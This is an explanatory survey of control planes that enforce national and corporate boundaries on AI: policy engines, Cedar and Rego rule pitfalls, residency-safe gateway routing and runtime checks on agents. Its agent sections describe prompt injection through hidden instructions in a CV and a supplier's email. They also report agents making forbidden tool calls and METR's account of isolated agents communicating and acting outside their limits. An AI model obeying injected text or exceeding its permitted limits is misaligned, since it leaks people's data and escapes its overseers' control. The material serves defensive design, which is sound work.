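# Control planes for enforcing national and corporate boundaries on AI systems

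## What a control plane is and what boundaries it enforces

A control plane is the part of a computer system that holds policy and decides what the rest of the system may do. The data plane carries out the work, which in an AI service means running the model, moving documents in and out of it, and calling other software. The control plane decides whether a given person may send a given request to a given model, which machines the model runs on, and what actions its output may trigger.

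Governments want control planes for AI to keep computation and data inside their territory, or to keep chips and models from a rival state. Companies want them so that staff use only approved models, and so that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by calling tools and taking actions over many steps) cannot pay an invoice nobody approved. Lawmakers have often focused on training instead. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging code for the most capable models. All three are based on the amount of computation used in training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU act and 10²⁶ in the US order. None includes inference, the running of a trained model to get an output. Control planes mostly work on inference and the hardware it runs on.

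### From routers to AI models

The term "control plane" comes from networking. A router, which passes packets of data between networks, has to choose routes for traffic and forward packets very fast. *The Road to SDN*, a history of programmable networks by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, defines the control plane as the part that decides how to handle traffic and the data plane as the part that forwards it according to those decisions. Early telephone networks kept the two separate, but conventional internet routers tightly combined them in each device, which made it hard for operators to predict or control the behavior of the whole network.

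Around 2001, researchers and operators began moving the control plane out of routers and into separate programs. Later that decade, an interface called OpenFlow let one program fill in the rule tables of many switches. Each rule matches some of the traffic and determines what the switch does with it, such as forward or drop it. The same switch can therefore act as a router or a firewall, depending on its rules.

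An airport has the same division. The movement of passengers and bags through the building is the data plane. The control plane is the security authority that keeps the rules and the no-fly list and tells its officers what to apply each day. The officers apply those rules to passengers and bags at the checkpoint, where the two planes meet.

Designers of AI systems have adopted the split between control plane and data plane almost unchanged. In *Brain API* (2026), a design for systems of AI agents, the control plane takes in a request, looks up which capabilities could serve it, applies the policies and produces an execution plan. The data plane, made up of back-end systems and the adapters that connect to them, carries out the plan and reports the outcome back. Unlike a network controller, which mostly chooses routes, an AI control plane mostly grants or refuses permission, so its components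 come from access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may use which resources.

### Decision points and enforcement points

NIST, the US standards agency, laid out those parts in its guide to zero-trust architecture, SP 800-207. Zero trust is an approach to security in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's own network. The *policy decision point* decides whether to allow or deny a proposed action. The *policy enforcement point* sits in the path of the action and carries out that decision. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the enforcement point the commands to put it into effect.

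Suppose an employee tries to open the personnel database from a company laptop. Software on the laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the administrator, which forwards it to the engine. If the engine approves, the administrator gives the laptop and the gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as a session key. Records start to flow only after that. The administrator closes the connection when the work is finished or a security alarm goes off. The request, the decision and the key travel on the control plane, while the personnel records travel on the data plane.

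The engine can weigh the user's identity, the state of the device, the time, the location, the sensitivity of the data and reports of current attacks. It may treat these as a checklist or combine them into a score. It may also look at the user's past requests. In NIST's example, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly asks for more than 100. An engine that judges each request alone can miss this, because each one falls within the officer's role. The engine can also enforce national borders. NIST mentions rules that refuse connections from overseas internet addresses, and rules that keep mobile devices away from certain resources while the devices are outside the company's home country.

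An enforcement point cannot control what happens beyond it. NIST compares this to an airport, where everyone past the checkpoint is trusted equally, whatever they do in the boarding area. The remedy is to put enforcement points as close as possible to what they protect. A gateway in front of an AI model, a server through which all requests to the model must pass, can inspect the question and the answer. If an agent then uses the answer to delete a file, only an enforcement point in front of the file system can stop it.

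### The reference monitor

The standard answer to what makes such a check trustworthy comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. It summarised the work of a panel on computers shared by people with different security clearances, each able to write and run programs. The panel assumed that one of the legitimate users was hostile. It proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor.

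- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism, and they too have to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that, no one can know whether it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson then checked a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, against the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check did not cover every access. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many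 to analyse. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson put little weight on failed break-in attempts, because they show only that the state of a system's security is unknown.

The three conditions concern the mechanism and leave the content of the rules open. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes a format for authorising high-risk AI actions, says that a reference monitor takes its policy from outside, and that a well-designed policy format does not guarantee that every action passes through the monitor. *Agenra* (2026), a rule language for AI agents, has a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The monitor's core is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs about the code. This gives much stronger assurance than Anderson's panel could have had for a working system, though it still depends on the compiler being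 correct. But the monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, and if an attacker controls the company directory, it can follow its rule perfectly and still accept the wrong address.

Anderson's concept presupposes that the system has reliably identified every user, that someone physically guards the machine, that the communication lines are secure and that the hardware works. An air base could arrange all of this, but a government that wants to limit what happens on chips in another country's data centre cannot assume any of it.

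### How far vendors stretch the term

In networking, *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) separates the control plane from a *management plane*, which monitors, configures and maintains the devices. Sellers of AI products often use "control plane" to cover both, along with other functions. *AGL-1* (2026) uses it for a company-wide layer that coordinates identity, policy, the origin of data, AI memory, agent actions and monitoring. Feamster and colleagues recall that marketing departments similarly sometimes applied the term "software-defined networking" to unrelated older ideas.

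Forrester, a research firm that evaluates software vendors, uses the term more narrowly, for agents only. Its *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* defines an agent control plane as one that "inventories, governs, orchestrates, and assures heterogeneous AI agents across vendors and domains". Its features include a catalogue of agents and their permissions, central policies that apply while agents run, monitoring, tools for coordinating agents, and an audit record. When it announced the evaluation, Forrester judged that such products existed only in an early and uneven form, mostly inside individual vendors' platforms.

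In networking terms, the catalogue, the monitoring and the audit record belong to management. They help a company find out what its agents have done, but cannot by themselves stop an agent from doing it. Forrester and *AGL-1* appear to disagree about where a control plane should sit. Forrester wants oversight outside the agent's execution loop, so that it keeps working when the agent misbehaves, while *AGL-1* places governance across the execution path. NIST's division of labour fits both, because the decision is made outside the agent and enforced in its path. A product with only the part outside the agent can detect a forbidden action only after it has happened, so it fails Anderson's condition that every access go through the check.

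### National and corporate boundaries

A national boundary can concern where a model runs, who may use it, or whose law applies to it, and a rule about one may not settle the others. If a hospital in Frankfurt uses a model on servers in Frankfurt that belong to an American company, the arrangement satisfies a rule about location but leaves open whose courts can demand the data. The Atlantic Council's *Sovereign remedies*, a survey of what states mean by sovereign AI, describes data sovereignty as a country's claim to legal jurisdiction over all data generated within its boundaries. The EU's data protection regulation and India's data protection act go further and can apply to processing abroad if it relates to people in their own territory. Two states can therefore have a legal claim on the same request.

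A legal claim over a system also doesn't guarantee the ability to act on it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. The paper gives power supplies and optical cables a large place in operational sovereignty, but the distinction holds without them. A ministry may have every legal right over a data centre whose administrators, encryption keys and software updates are all under foreign control. Sovereign clouds are meant to close this gap by putting those things under the control of one jurisdiction or the customer.

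Corporate boundaries determine which staff may use which models, with what data and for what actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides what an AI system may do into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and points out that ordinary access control governs only the first. An access list can specify whether an agent may open a customer's file, but not whether it may infer from the file that the customer is ill, or cancel her insurance. A company must also follow its model provider's terms of use, which can exclude certain countries, customers or purposes.

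A state rarely has its own enforcement point in the path of an AI request, so it generally relies on a company to run one. The company then applies the state's rules through the same system as its own.

### What can be controlled, and what has to be proved

A boundary on AI can apply to five main things, and a rule about any of them depends on a fact that someone has to establish.

| What is controlled | Example of a rule | What someone has to establish |
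|---|---|---|
| Chips | This chip may not go to a given country or to firms based there | Where the chip is, and who ultimately owns its holder |
| Model weights | Only approved machines may load this model | Which device and which software are asking |
| Data | Patient records stay in the country | Where storage and processing take place |
| Requests | Only this department may query this model | Who is asking |
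| Actions | An agent may issue refunds, but only for open complaints | For whom the agent acts, and for what purpose |

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a special case among these because anyone who has them can run the model without going through the provider, which then cannot check their requests.

The facts in the last column are claims about location, identity, ownership or purpose, and a machine can check some of them much better than others. Passwords, certificates and hardware keys give decent evidence of identity. Internet addresses give weaker evidence of location, and some schemes time a chip's replies to limit how far away it can be. Ownership is recorded in company registers and contracts, outside the computer system. Purpose is the hardest to check, since the system has little to go on besides what the user states and how the user behaves. NIST insists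 that a company recognise its own devices by credentials it has issued, because a device can fake identifiers such as its network hardware address. In every row of the table, an enforcement point can work correctly and still allow the wrong request if it relies on a false claim.

*Remote attestation* is a strong technique for checking one sort of claim, about which device or software is answering. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes it in terms of an attester, a verifier and a relying party. The attester is the machine being checked. In a typical design, it starts from a component that malicious code can hardly alter, often with its own secret key. As the machine boots, that component measures the first piece of software before starting it, in effect taking its fingerprint. That software measures the next piece, and so on up to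 the operating system or beyond. The machine signs the measurements and sends them to the verifier, which compares them with the values it expects and passes the result to the relying party, which decides whether to go ahead. A company can use this to protect a model by shipping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a machine that passes. The proof covers the hardware and the software that the machine measured. It doesn't identify the person at the keyboard, and an accurate measurement of bad software is still valid. The RATS architecture accordingly treats trustworthiness as a quality of the machine and trust as a choice that the relying party makes.

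How far any of these proofs can be trusted also depends on who has a reason to cheat. Ansari sorts adversaries by role. A user may spread forbidden requests over many accounts, and someone who retrains a model may strip out its refusals. The company that runs the model may lie about which model it is running, or subvert the attestation. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on running models, and fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial use. By his analysis, these fifteen are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. He rated none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on evidence from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. The finding about states is consistent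 with Anderson's exclusions, since a state that owns the building has physical access to the machine.

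## Checking each request to a model

The simplest place for a company to apply rules about AI is a gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one at a regulated financial-services company. The gateway sits in front of models from several vendors and runs on Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer's German subsidiary wants a model to summarise a customer's file. Her software sends the file and her instruction to the gateway, which authenticates her with a company-issued credential. The gateway then gathers the facts the rules depend on: her role, her location, the class of the data, the model she wants and the region where that model runs. Her role comes from the company directory. The data class may come from a label on the file, and the region from a list of endpoints, the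 network addresses used to reach models. The financial company's gateway looks up the caller's current place in the organisation at every request, so that model restrictions and budgets stay up to date when the company reorganises.

A policy engine then evaluates the rules. If it allows the request, a router picks an endpoint. Before the text goes to an outside vendor, the gateway can search it for personal or payment data and block the request, delete the data or replace it with pseudonyms. The financial company sets this policy separately for each use case. Its gateway also adds the vendor's credential and never returns it to the caller. An employee therefore can't use the company's key to call the vendor directly, though she can still paste the file into a personal account that bypasses the gateway.

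Finally, the gateway logs each request. At the financial company, the log ties each request and its cost to a person or a registered application. An auditor needs more than that, and *AGL-1* lists what a record of a policy decision should contain: the policy's identifier and version, the attributes that the engine evaluated, the result, the time, and any exception that someone approved. Without the version, an auditor who finds a suspicious request from last March can't tell whether the check failed or the rule was different then.

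Part of the text in a request may not come from the employee. Many applications search the company's documents and add the passages closest in meaning to her question. *AGL-1* points out that such a search can return documents she has no right to open, because it selects passages by meaning without regard to permissions. A gateway that checks only her role and chosen model will not catch this, so the application has to check her rights to each document during the search. *AGL-1* is a proposed design and gives no figures on how often such leaks occur.

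The designers also have to decide what happens when part of the gateway breaks. At the financial company, access control and data protection *fail closed*, meaning requests stop when the check is down. Logging *fails open*, so requests continue without it. This keeps staff working, but the log can have gaps from when something was going wrong, which weakens it as evidence. A gateway with an invalid configuration does not start.

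### How the rules combine

The engine needs a fixed way to settle rules that disagree. Cedar, a policy language that Amazon's cloud business AWS developed, describes each request by its principal (who is asking), action, resource and context (any other facts). Each policy either permits or forbids something. The engine tests all of them against the request and combines the results in this order:

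1. If any "forbid" policy applies, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any "permit" policy applies, the answer is allow.
3. If no policy applies, the answer is deny.

Cedar's engine denies access by default, and one prohibition overrides any number of permits. The order in which the engine reads the policies doesn't affect the decision. According to the AWS Security Blog, AWS proved these properties with automated reasoning, in which software establishes that a statement holds for every possible input.

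The insurer's rule is that a German customer's file may go only to an endpoint in the EU. In Cedar it takes two short policies, with the endpoint as the resource:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"GermanSubsidiary",
  action == Action::"sendPrompt",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"sendPrompt",
  resource
)
when { context.dataClass == "german-customer" }
unless { resource.region == "EU" };
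```

The prohibition covers every sender, because a colleague in another country shouldn't be able to send the file abroad either. When the claims handler sends the file to an endpoint in Frankfurt, the request is allowed, because the permit applies and the prohibition doesn't cover endpoints in the EU.

If an administrator adds an endpoint and forgets to record its region, the "unless" line refers to a value that doesn't exist, and evaluating the prohibition ends in an error. Cedar skips any policy that ends in an error, so only the permit is left, and the file goes to an endpoint in an unknown country. A file without a data class causes the same failure.

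Cedar's designers decided against denying every request when any policy fails, because an application that worked with 100 policies could start refusing everything after someone added a faulty 101st. Cedar does report which policies failed, so a gateway that handles personal data can refuse a request if any policy failed. Whoever writes the rule can also use the condition `resource has region && resource.region == "EU"`, which is false when the region is missing, so the prohibition applies.

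Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that companies use for many kinds of software, leaves more decisions to the policy's author. In its language, Rego, the names "allow" and "deny" have no built-in meaning. As Open Policy Agent's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the author writes another rule to decide which takes precedence. A common version denies requests by default and grants one if "allow" is true and "deny" is not. An author could also allow requests by default and list only what to refuse. This lets a company tighten a running system gradually, but it lets through any bad request that nobody anticipated.

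Rego rules can also go wrong when a value is missing. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* states that any comparison with an undefined value is itself undefined, even "is not equal to". A rule that denies a request when `input.region != "EU"` therefore never denies a request to an endpoint without a region. With the condition `not input.region == "EU"`, the rule does deny that request. A reviewer could easily approve the wrong condition because the two look equivalent in English.

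Open Policy Agent can return a list of the endpoints that may receive a file, or the fields that a gateway must delete first. Cedar returns only allow or deny, but it is easier to audit because a prohibition overrides every permit, including permits added later. In Rego, Open Policy Agent's policy language, an auditor also has to find the rule that combines the others and check how it does so.

### When the route changes after the check

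The policy engine allows the claims handler's request, and the router sends it to Frankfurt. The Frankfurt endpoint times out, so the router selects a standby in Virginia. The engine's approval covered only Frankfurt. If the gateway evaluates the policy again with the Virginia endpoint as the resource, the prohibition applies and the engine denies the request. The gateway can then try Paris or return an error. If it reuses the earlier "allow" for the retry, the customer's file leaves the EU, even though the rule was correct and the engine applied it correctly.

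The way gateways often retry requests makes this easy to get wrong. *ContinuityBench* (2026) finds that LiteLLM and Portkey both handle failures one request at a time, by sending the same payload to another provider. If a company allows names in text that goes to its own model, a retry at an outside vendor also sends the names unless the gateway redacts the text again. LiteLLM can restrict a customer's requests to the EU, but only if an administrator turns on a setting that runs checks before each call. The response then includes a header with the region that served the request, which the company can compare with its rule.

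Another remedy is to make the permitted fallbacks part of the policy. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) defines a route as a provider, a model, an account and an exact endpoint address. The client's contract for a request lists the routes and fallbacks the client accepts, the gateway operator has a policy in the same language, and the gateway may use only what both allow. If they allow endpoint B only after endpoint A has failed, going straight to B is a violation. So is using an address they haven't allowed, even if it runs the same model for the same provider. Endpoints in Frankfurt and Virginia therefore count as separate routes.

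These checks work only if the gateway knows a request's destination, but a cloud provider may choose the destination after the request leaves the gateway. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, offers "global" routing, which can send a request to any supported commercial region and costs about 10% less than routing within one geography. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, one of Bedrock's permission checks uses a version of the model that belongs to no region, and sets the region to "unspecified" instead of the real destination.

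The effect depends on how the customer wrote the rule. A rule that denies a named region, such as one in Oregon, never matches "unspecified", so it doesn't block global routing. A rule that denies every region outside an approved list blocks it, because "unspecified" isn't on the list. An administrator who then adds "unspecified" to get the service working has approved every region that global routing can reach. A company with a residency rule should leave "unspecified" off the list or add AWS's explicit prohibition of global routing.

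Bedrock also offers routing within one geography, such as the EU, and AWS recommends it to customers with residency requirements. But AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* warns customers not to rely on the geographic prefix, because destinations can differ with the region that makes the call, so customers need the list of destinations for every region they plan to call from. Requests can also go to regions that the customer never enabled, and AWS may store prompts and answers there to detect abuse. The log records where each request ran, so a company can find a violation afterwards.

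In other products, a setting that an administrator may not know about sends overflow requests abroad. Microsoft lets its Copilot assistant process European customers' requests in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. This is on by default for eligible organisations that signed up after March 25, 2026, but an administrator can turn it off. Stored data stays in the EU, apart from limited pseudonymised data. Salesforce's *Geo-Aware Model Routing for Agentforce Vibes* describes a similar arrangement for a coding tool. The tool's regional routing uses the United States as its final fallback, and customers have to enable another Salesforce product, Data 360, before they can turn that fallback off.

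Even when a model stays inside the border, its prompts, answers and debugging records may flow to a monitoring service abroad, as Alistair Macrae of the security firm e2e-assure points out in TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer*. A residency rule that covers only the model's endpoint will miss this copy of the customer's data, so the gateway has to apply the same rule to the monitoring service.

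### Exact checks and statistical ones

A check on region or role gives the right answer every time if the list of endpoints and the company directory are correct, and an auditor can repeat it. A program can only estimate whether a text contains a secret, because that depends on meaning, and a secret such as a patient's history or an unannounced merger has no fixed form. Payment card numbers fall in between. They have a known length and a check digit, so a program can find the well-formed ones, although about one random number in ten also passes the check-digit test.

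*ComplianceGate* (2026) uses an estimate of this sort to enforce residency. Before any large model reads a query, a classifier assigns probabilities for how complex and how sensitive the query is. The classifier was trained on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on 50,000 examples from the field where it would work. Queries with personal data go to local endpoints, and simple queries without it may go to smaller models in other regions. *ComplianceGate* presents this as compliance by architecture rather than by policy, but the architecture only guarantees that each query is routed according to its label. If the classifier misses the personal data in a query, the query can go abroad.

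Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when sensitive text is rare. If a company sends 1,000,000 requests and 0.1% contain something sensitive, a detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will catch 950 sensitive requests and miss 50. It will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 alarms will be correct. The table compares this with a more precise detector and with a department that handles sensitive text more often. All figures are illustrative.

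| Sensitive requests | Harmless requests flagged | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 5% | 1% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 83.3% |

Cutting the detector's false-alarm rate by a factor of ten still leaves about half of its alarms false. A larger share of alarms is correct if the company instead runs the original detector only where sensitive text is common, such as in the claims department. The company can select those requests with exact checks on the sender's department or the file's label.

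The harm from false alarms depends on what the gateway does with flagged requests. If it blocks them, 9,990 people have harmless work refused, and some of them will look for a way around the gateway. If it sends them to an EU endpoint instead, the only harm may be a slower or weaker model. The company can then set the detector to flag more text and miss less. *ComplianceGate* has this advantage because it redirects sensitive queries rather than refusing them.

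The 50 missed requests are harder to deal with because each one is a violation under a strict residency rule. A detector alone is therefore a poor way to enforce such a rule. It is better used on unlabelled text, after an exact check has handled the rest. Users can also reword or encode a secret to get it past the detector, so its catch rate on ordinary text is weak evidence of how well it catches deliberate leaks.

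Detectors also add delay. Comparing a role or region with a rule takes very little computation, while a classifier has to process the whole text before the gateway can release it. Checking the answer is harder because users expect to see it appear word by word. The gateway must either hold the answer back until the check finishes or risk showing the start of one it later blocks. The financial company required its gateway to add only a small delay that stays stable under load.

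### One objective, several laws

"EU only" is easy to enforce because someone has already turned a law into a list of regions. A bank that works in several countries has to do this for many rules at once. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proposes a method as part of ARIA, an architecture for governing AI in finance. The bank writes each control objective once, in terms that don't depend on a country, such as "do not discriminate" or "explain a refusal of credit". It then maps the objective to the wording of each law that applies, checks the mapped rules for conflicts, and sends any conflict to people accountable for the decision.

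The mapping also links each question that a supervisor may ask to the laws behind it and the evidence that can answer it. These are some of the entries, slightly simplified:

| Question | Laws and guidance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Are the fair-lending rules and national mappings consistent? | EU AI Act, articles 9 and 17; US Equal Credit Opportunity Act; Singapore's FEAT principles for AI in finance | The mappings, with a record of exceptions and amendments |
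| Do the systems together still act as the bank expected? | EU AI Act, article 26; US model-risk guidance SR 26-2; UK Consumer Duty | Comparison of observed and expected decisions over time |
| Can the bank notice a change and step in before harm occurs? | EU AI Act, article 26; SR 26-2; FEAT principles | Logs of policy decisions and of interventions |

A company can therefore use one well-kept log to answer supervisors in several countries. The ARIA paper comes from the AI lab of the Santander banking group, but it presents ARIA as a research design rather than a system Santander runs. It also says that its mapping is not a legal interpretation, so a lawyer would still have to confirm each entry.

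A company can avoid much of this work by applying the strictest rule everywhere. *ComplianceGate* comes close to this by treating the EU's data protection regulation, the rules of India's central bank and securities regulator, and India's data protection act as a single ban on moving personal data across borders during processing. This is simple to enforce but stricter than the EU regulation, which allows transfers abroad under certain conditions. The approach fails when laws conflict, for instance when one country orders a company to keep a record that another orders it to delete. A person then has to decide, because neither rule is the stricter one.

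### When every check passes and the result is still unlawful

A policy engine usually checks one request at a time, but some laws apply to the pattern that many decisions make together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use a small mathematical example to argue that a bank can pass every local check and still produce a pattern that fair-lending law may treat as discrimination.

Two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy. One group has thin credit files, so the bank's estimates for its members are less certain. Each scoring program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

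score = estimate − λ × uncertainty + random error

λ is how heavily the program penalizes uncertainty, and the program approves applicants whose score reaches a cut-off. With λ = 0.3, an estimate of 0.5 for a typical applicant in both groups, and no random error, an applicant with a full file and an uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.41. An applicant with a thin file and an uncertainty of 0.65 scores 0.305. At a cut-off of 0.4, the bank approves the first and refuses the second, although both are equally likely to repay. The local check tests whether two applicants with the same score get the same decision. Every program passes because applicants with the same score always do.

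The example would work just as well with a single program. It shows that the check measured consistency when it should have measured outcomes. The paper's simulation adds interaction between programs: 200 scoring programs adjust their aversion to uncertainty in response to the same signal about the bank's losses. Over 400 steps, the gap between the groups' approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points without a single violation of the local check. The programs are simple formulas rather than language models, and the conditions were chosen to show the mechanism. The result makes the failure plausible but doesn't show how common it is in real banks.

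Their remedy is to monitor the decisions of all the systems together. One of the proposed measures compares the mix of decisions that the bank observes with the mix it expected:

M₂ = 1 − D(observed, expected) / log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they have nothing in common, so M₂ runs from 1 down to 0. In a second simulation, the systems first changed their mix of permitted actions and only later took a prohibited one. M₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, against 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions, with false alarms at or below 5% for both. The simulation was deliberately designed to follow that sequence, which favours M₂. The measure can also miss a harm that leaves the overall mix unchanged. If a bank refuses more people with short credit histories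 and refuses equally fewer other applicants, the total number of refusals stays the same, and M₂ does not change unless the bank counts the groups separately.

In the lending simulation, a controller that measured the approval gap directly and reduced the authority of the most cautious programs held the gap at 5.2 points, just above the 5-point limit. This controller is idealised because it measures the gap without error. A real bank would have to work with delays and unreliable data on who belongs to which group. Its gateway could supply some of the necessary records, but only for decisions that pass through it, and only if it logs each decision's outcome as well as the request.

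## Controlling what AI agents do inside a company

A gateway in front of a model finishes its checks once the answer is sent, but an agent then goes on to open files, query databases, send e-mail and change records, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It needs credentials to do this, and a company may let it use an employee's.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) warn in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent inherits a person's access but not the person's normal way of using it. The personnel officer in NIST's example opens 20 to 30 records a day. An agent using her password could read every record in the database in a morning and feed the text to the model. Some of that text may come from outsiders. A model receives instructions and data in the same form, so a sentence hidden in a job applicant's CV can change what the agent does next.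 Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Other dangers appear only when an agent combines tools. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool.

Writing the company's rules into an agent's instructions helps, but many violations remain. In tests in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents without the written policy made forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes that contained a threat. Agents that had the policy broke it far less often but still made substantial errors. Three external AI models that checked each proposed call let through 10% to 17% of the attacks. Most of the designs below therefore treat the agent's model as untrusted and put fixed rules between it and the company's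 systems.

### Registers, identities and delegated rights

A company can't control agents it doesn't know about, so it needs a register of them. Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365 as a control plane for agents, with a register as a central part. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, gives each agent its own identity, as it does for users and devices. Administrators can also assign each agent a person responsible for it, whom Microsoft calls a "sponsor". Because the agent has a separate identity, administrators can tell from the log whether an employee or her agent opened a file.

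Permissions come from a template called a blueprint. According to Microsoft, an administrator approves a blueprint once, every agent made from it inherits the settings, and disabling it shuts down all of those agents at once. But administrators can't find a new blueprint in the Agent 365 register until someone enters it there. Microsoft also lets administrators with the right role view the list without a special license but requires one for agent access rules, so a company can have a complete list of its agents without enforcing any access rules on them.

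*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that agents hold no standing credentials. Instead, the identity service issues a short-lived credential that covers only the rights needed for the current action. If an attacker takes over the agent, the stolen credential gives little access and soon expires.

Agents also pass work to other agents. Suppose the personnel officer may read salary files, read leave records and send e-mail outside the company. She gives a planning agent the first and third of these rights for two hours. The planning agent gives a sub-agent the right to read salary files for ten minutes. Tallam requires each set of rights K to lie within the one before it:

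K₂ ⊆ K₁ ⊆ K₀

The sub-agent has only the unexpired rights that appear in every set along the chain, so it can read salary files for ten minutes and do nothing else. If it tries to send e-mail, the system blocks it, even if its own account could normally do so. Common sign-in protocols keep only one link of the chain, often the latest caller, so they lose the information needed to work out these rights. Tallam's software computed the correct rights for all 5,000 randomly generated chains and rejected every attempt to pass on a right that the giver lacked.

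The planning agent, however, still holds both the right to read salaries and the right to write to outsiders.

### The check at each tool call

An AI model cannot change anything by itself. It proposes tool calls, and other software runs them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that blocks every call by default. The company writes rules in Cedar, the policy language from the previous section, to allow specific calls. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny. AWS made the product generally available on March 3, 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

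One rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows refunds only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The name comes from John's sign-in token, which the model can't alter. The model supplies the amount, so the rule limits it. An administrator can first run a rule in an AWS log-only mode, which records what the rule would have decided but blocks nothing.

Cedar checks each call without any record of earlier ones. This makes its rules fast and easy to analyse, but it also means that ten separate $499 refunds would all pass John's rule. A company could have other software count the refunds and add the total to each request, though Tallam considers this kind of workaround slow and prone to error.

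*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks each call an agent makes against the company's database and a journal of earlier events. A rule can therefore require an agent to look up an order before changing it, or to change an order only once. The gate records a call before running it, so an agent that gets no reply can't make the same payment twice. A customer's approval covers one exact call and can be used only once, and text in a document claiming that the customer has agreed has no effect. If a value is missing, the gate refuses the call, whereas Cedar would skip the rule.

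These controls work only on calls that pass through the gate. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) warns that an agent able to write and run code may reach a system directly. The paper's design assumes that the surrounding environment has no such routes, but does not guarantee it. The independent evaluator METR reported that in July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated with one another and acted outside their limits. For high-risk work, Kaptein and colleagues advise restricting code execution or confining it to a closed environment.

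### When two permitted steps make a breach

Suppose the personnel officer asks her agent to check the March payroll against the salary file and then answer a training company's question about an invoice. The training company's email contains hidden instructions to paste the salary list into the reply.

| Step | Rule for the single call | Rule for the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Allow: she works in personnel | Allow, and record that the agent has touched data of sensitivity 4 out of 5 |
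| Read the training company's e-mail | Allow | Allow; the record stays at 4 |
| Send the reply | Allow: she may write to suppliers | Score of 0.8, so block it or ask a person |

Each single-call rule works as its author intended, but the salaries still leave the company. If the agent had answered the e-mail before opening the salary file, the same reply would have scored 0.

The last column follows Kaptein and colleagues, who define a policy j as a function:

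πⱼ(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent with its registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the step it proposes, and Σ is the company's record across all its agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The function must give the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. For outgoing data, the example policy divides the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has touched by the top of the scale, which gives 4/5 here. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the formula, because they make a bad step less likely but don't evaluate it.

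The common record Σ matters when agents share work. If a planning agent reads the salary file and a sub-agent sends the e-mail, neither agent's path contains both steps, and only Σ connects them. Kaptein and colleagues leave open exactly what a sub-agent should report back, but they want it to include at least the highest sensitivity level of the data it touched.

The company then combines its policies into one score for the step:

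v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

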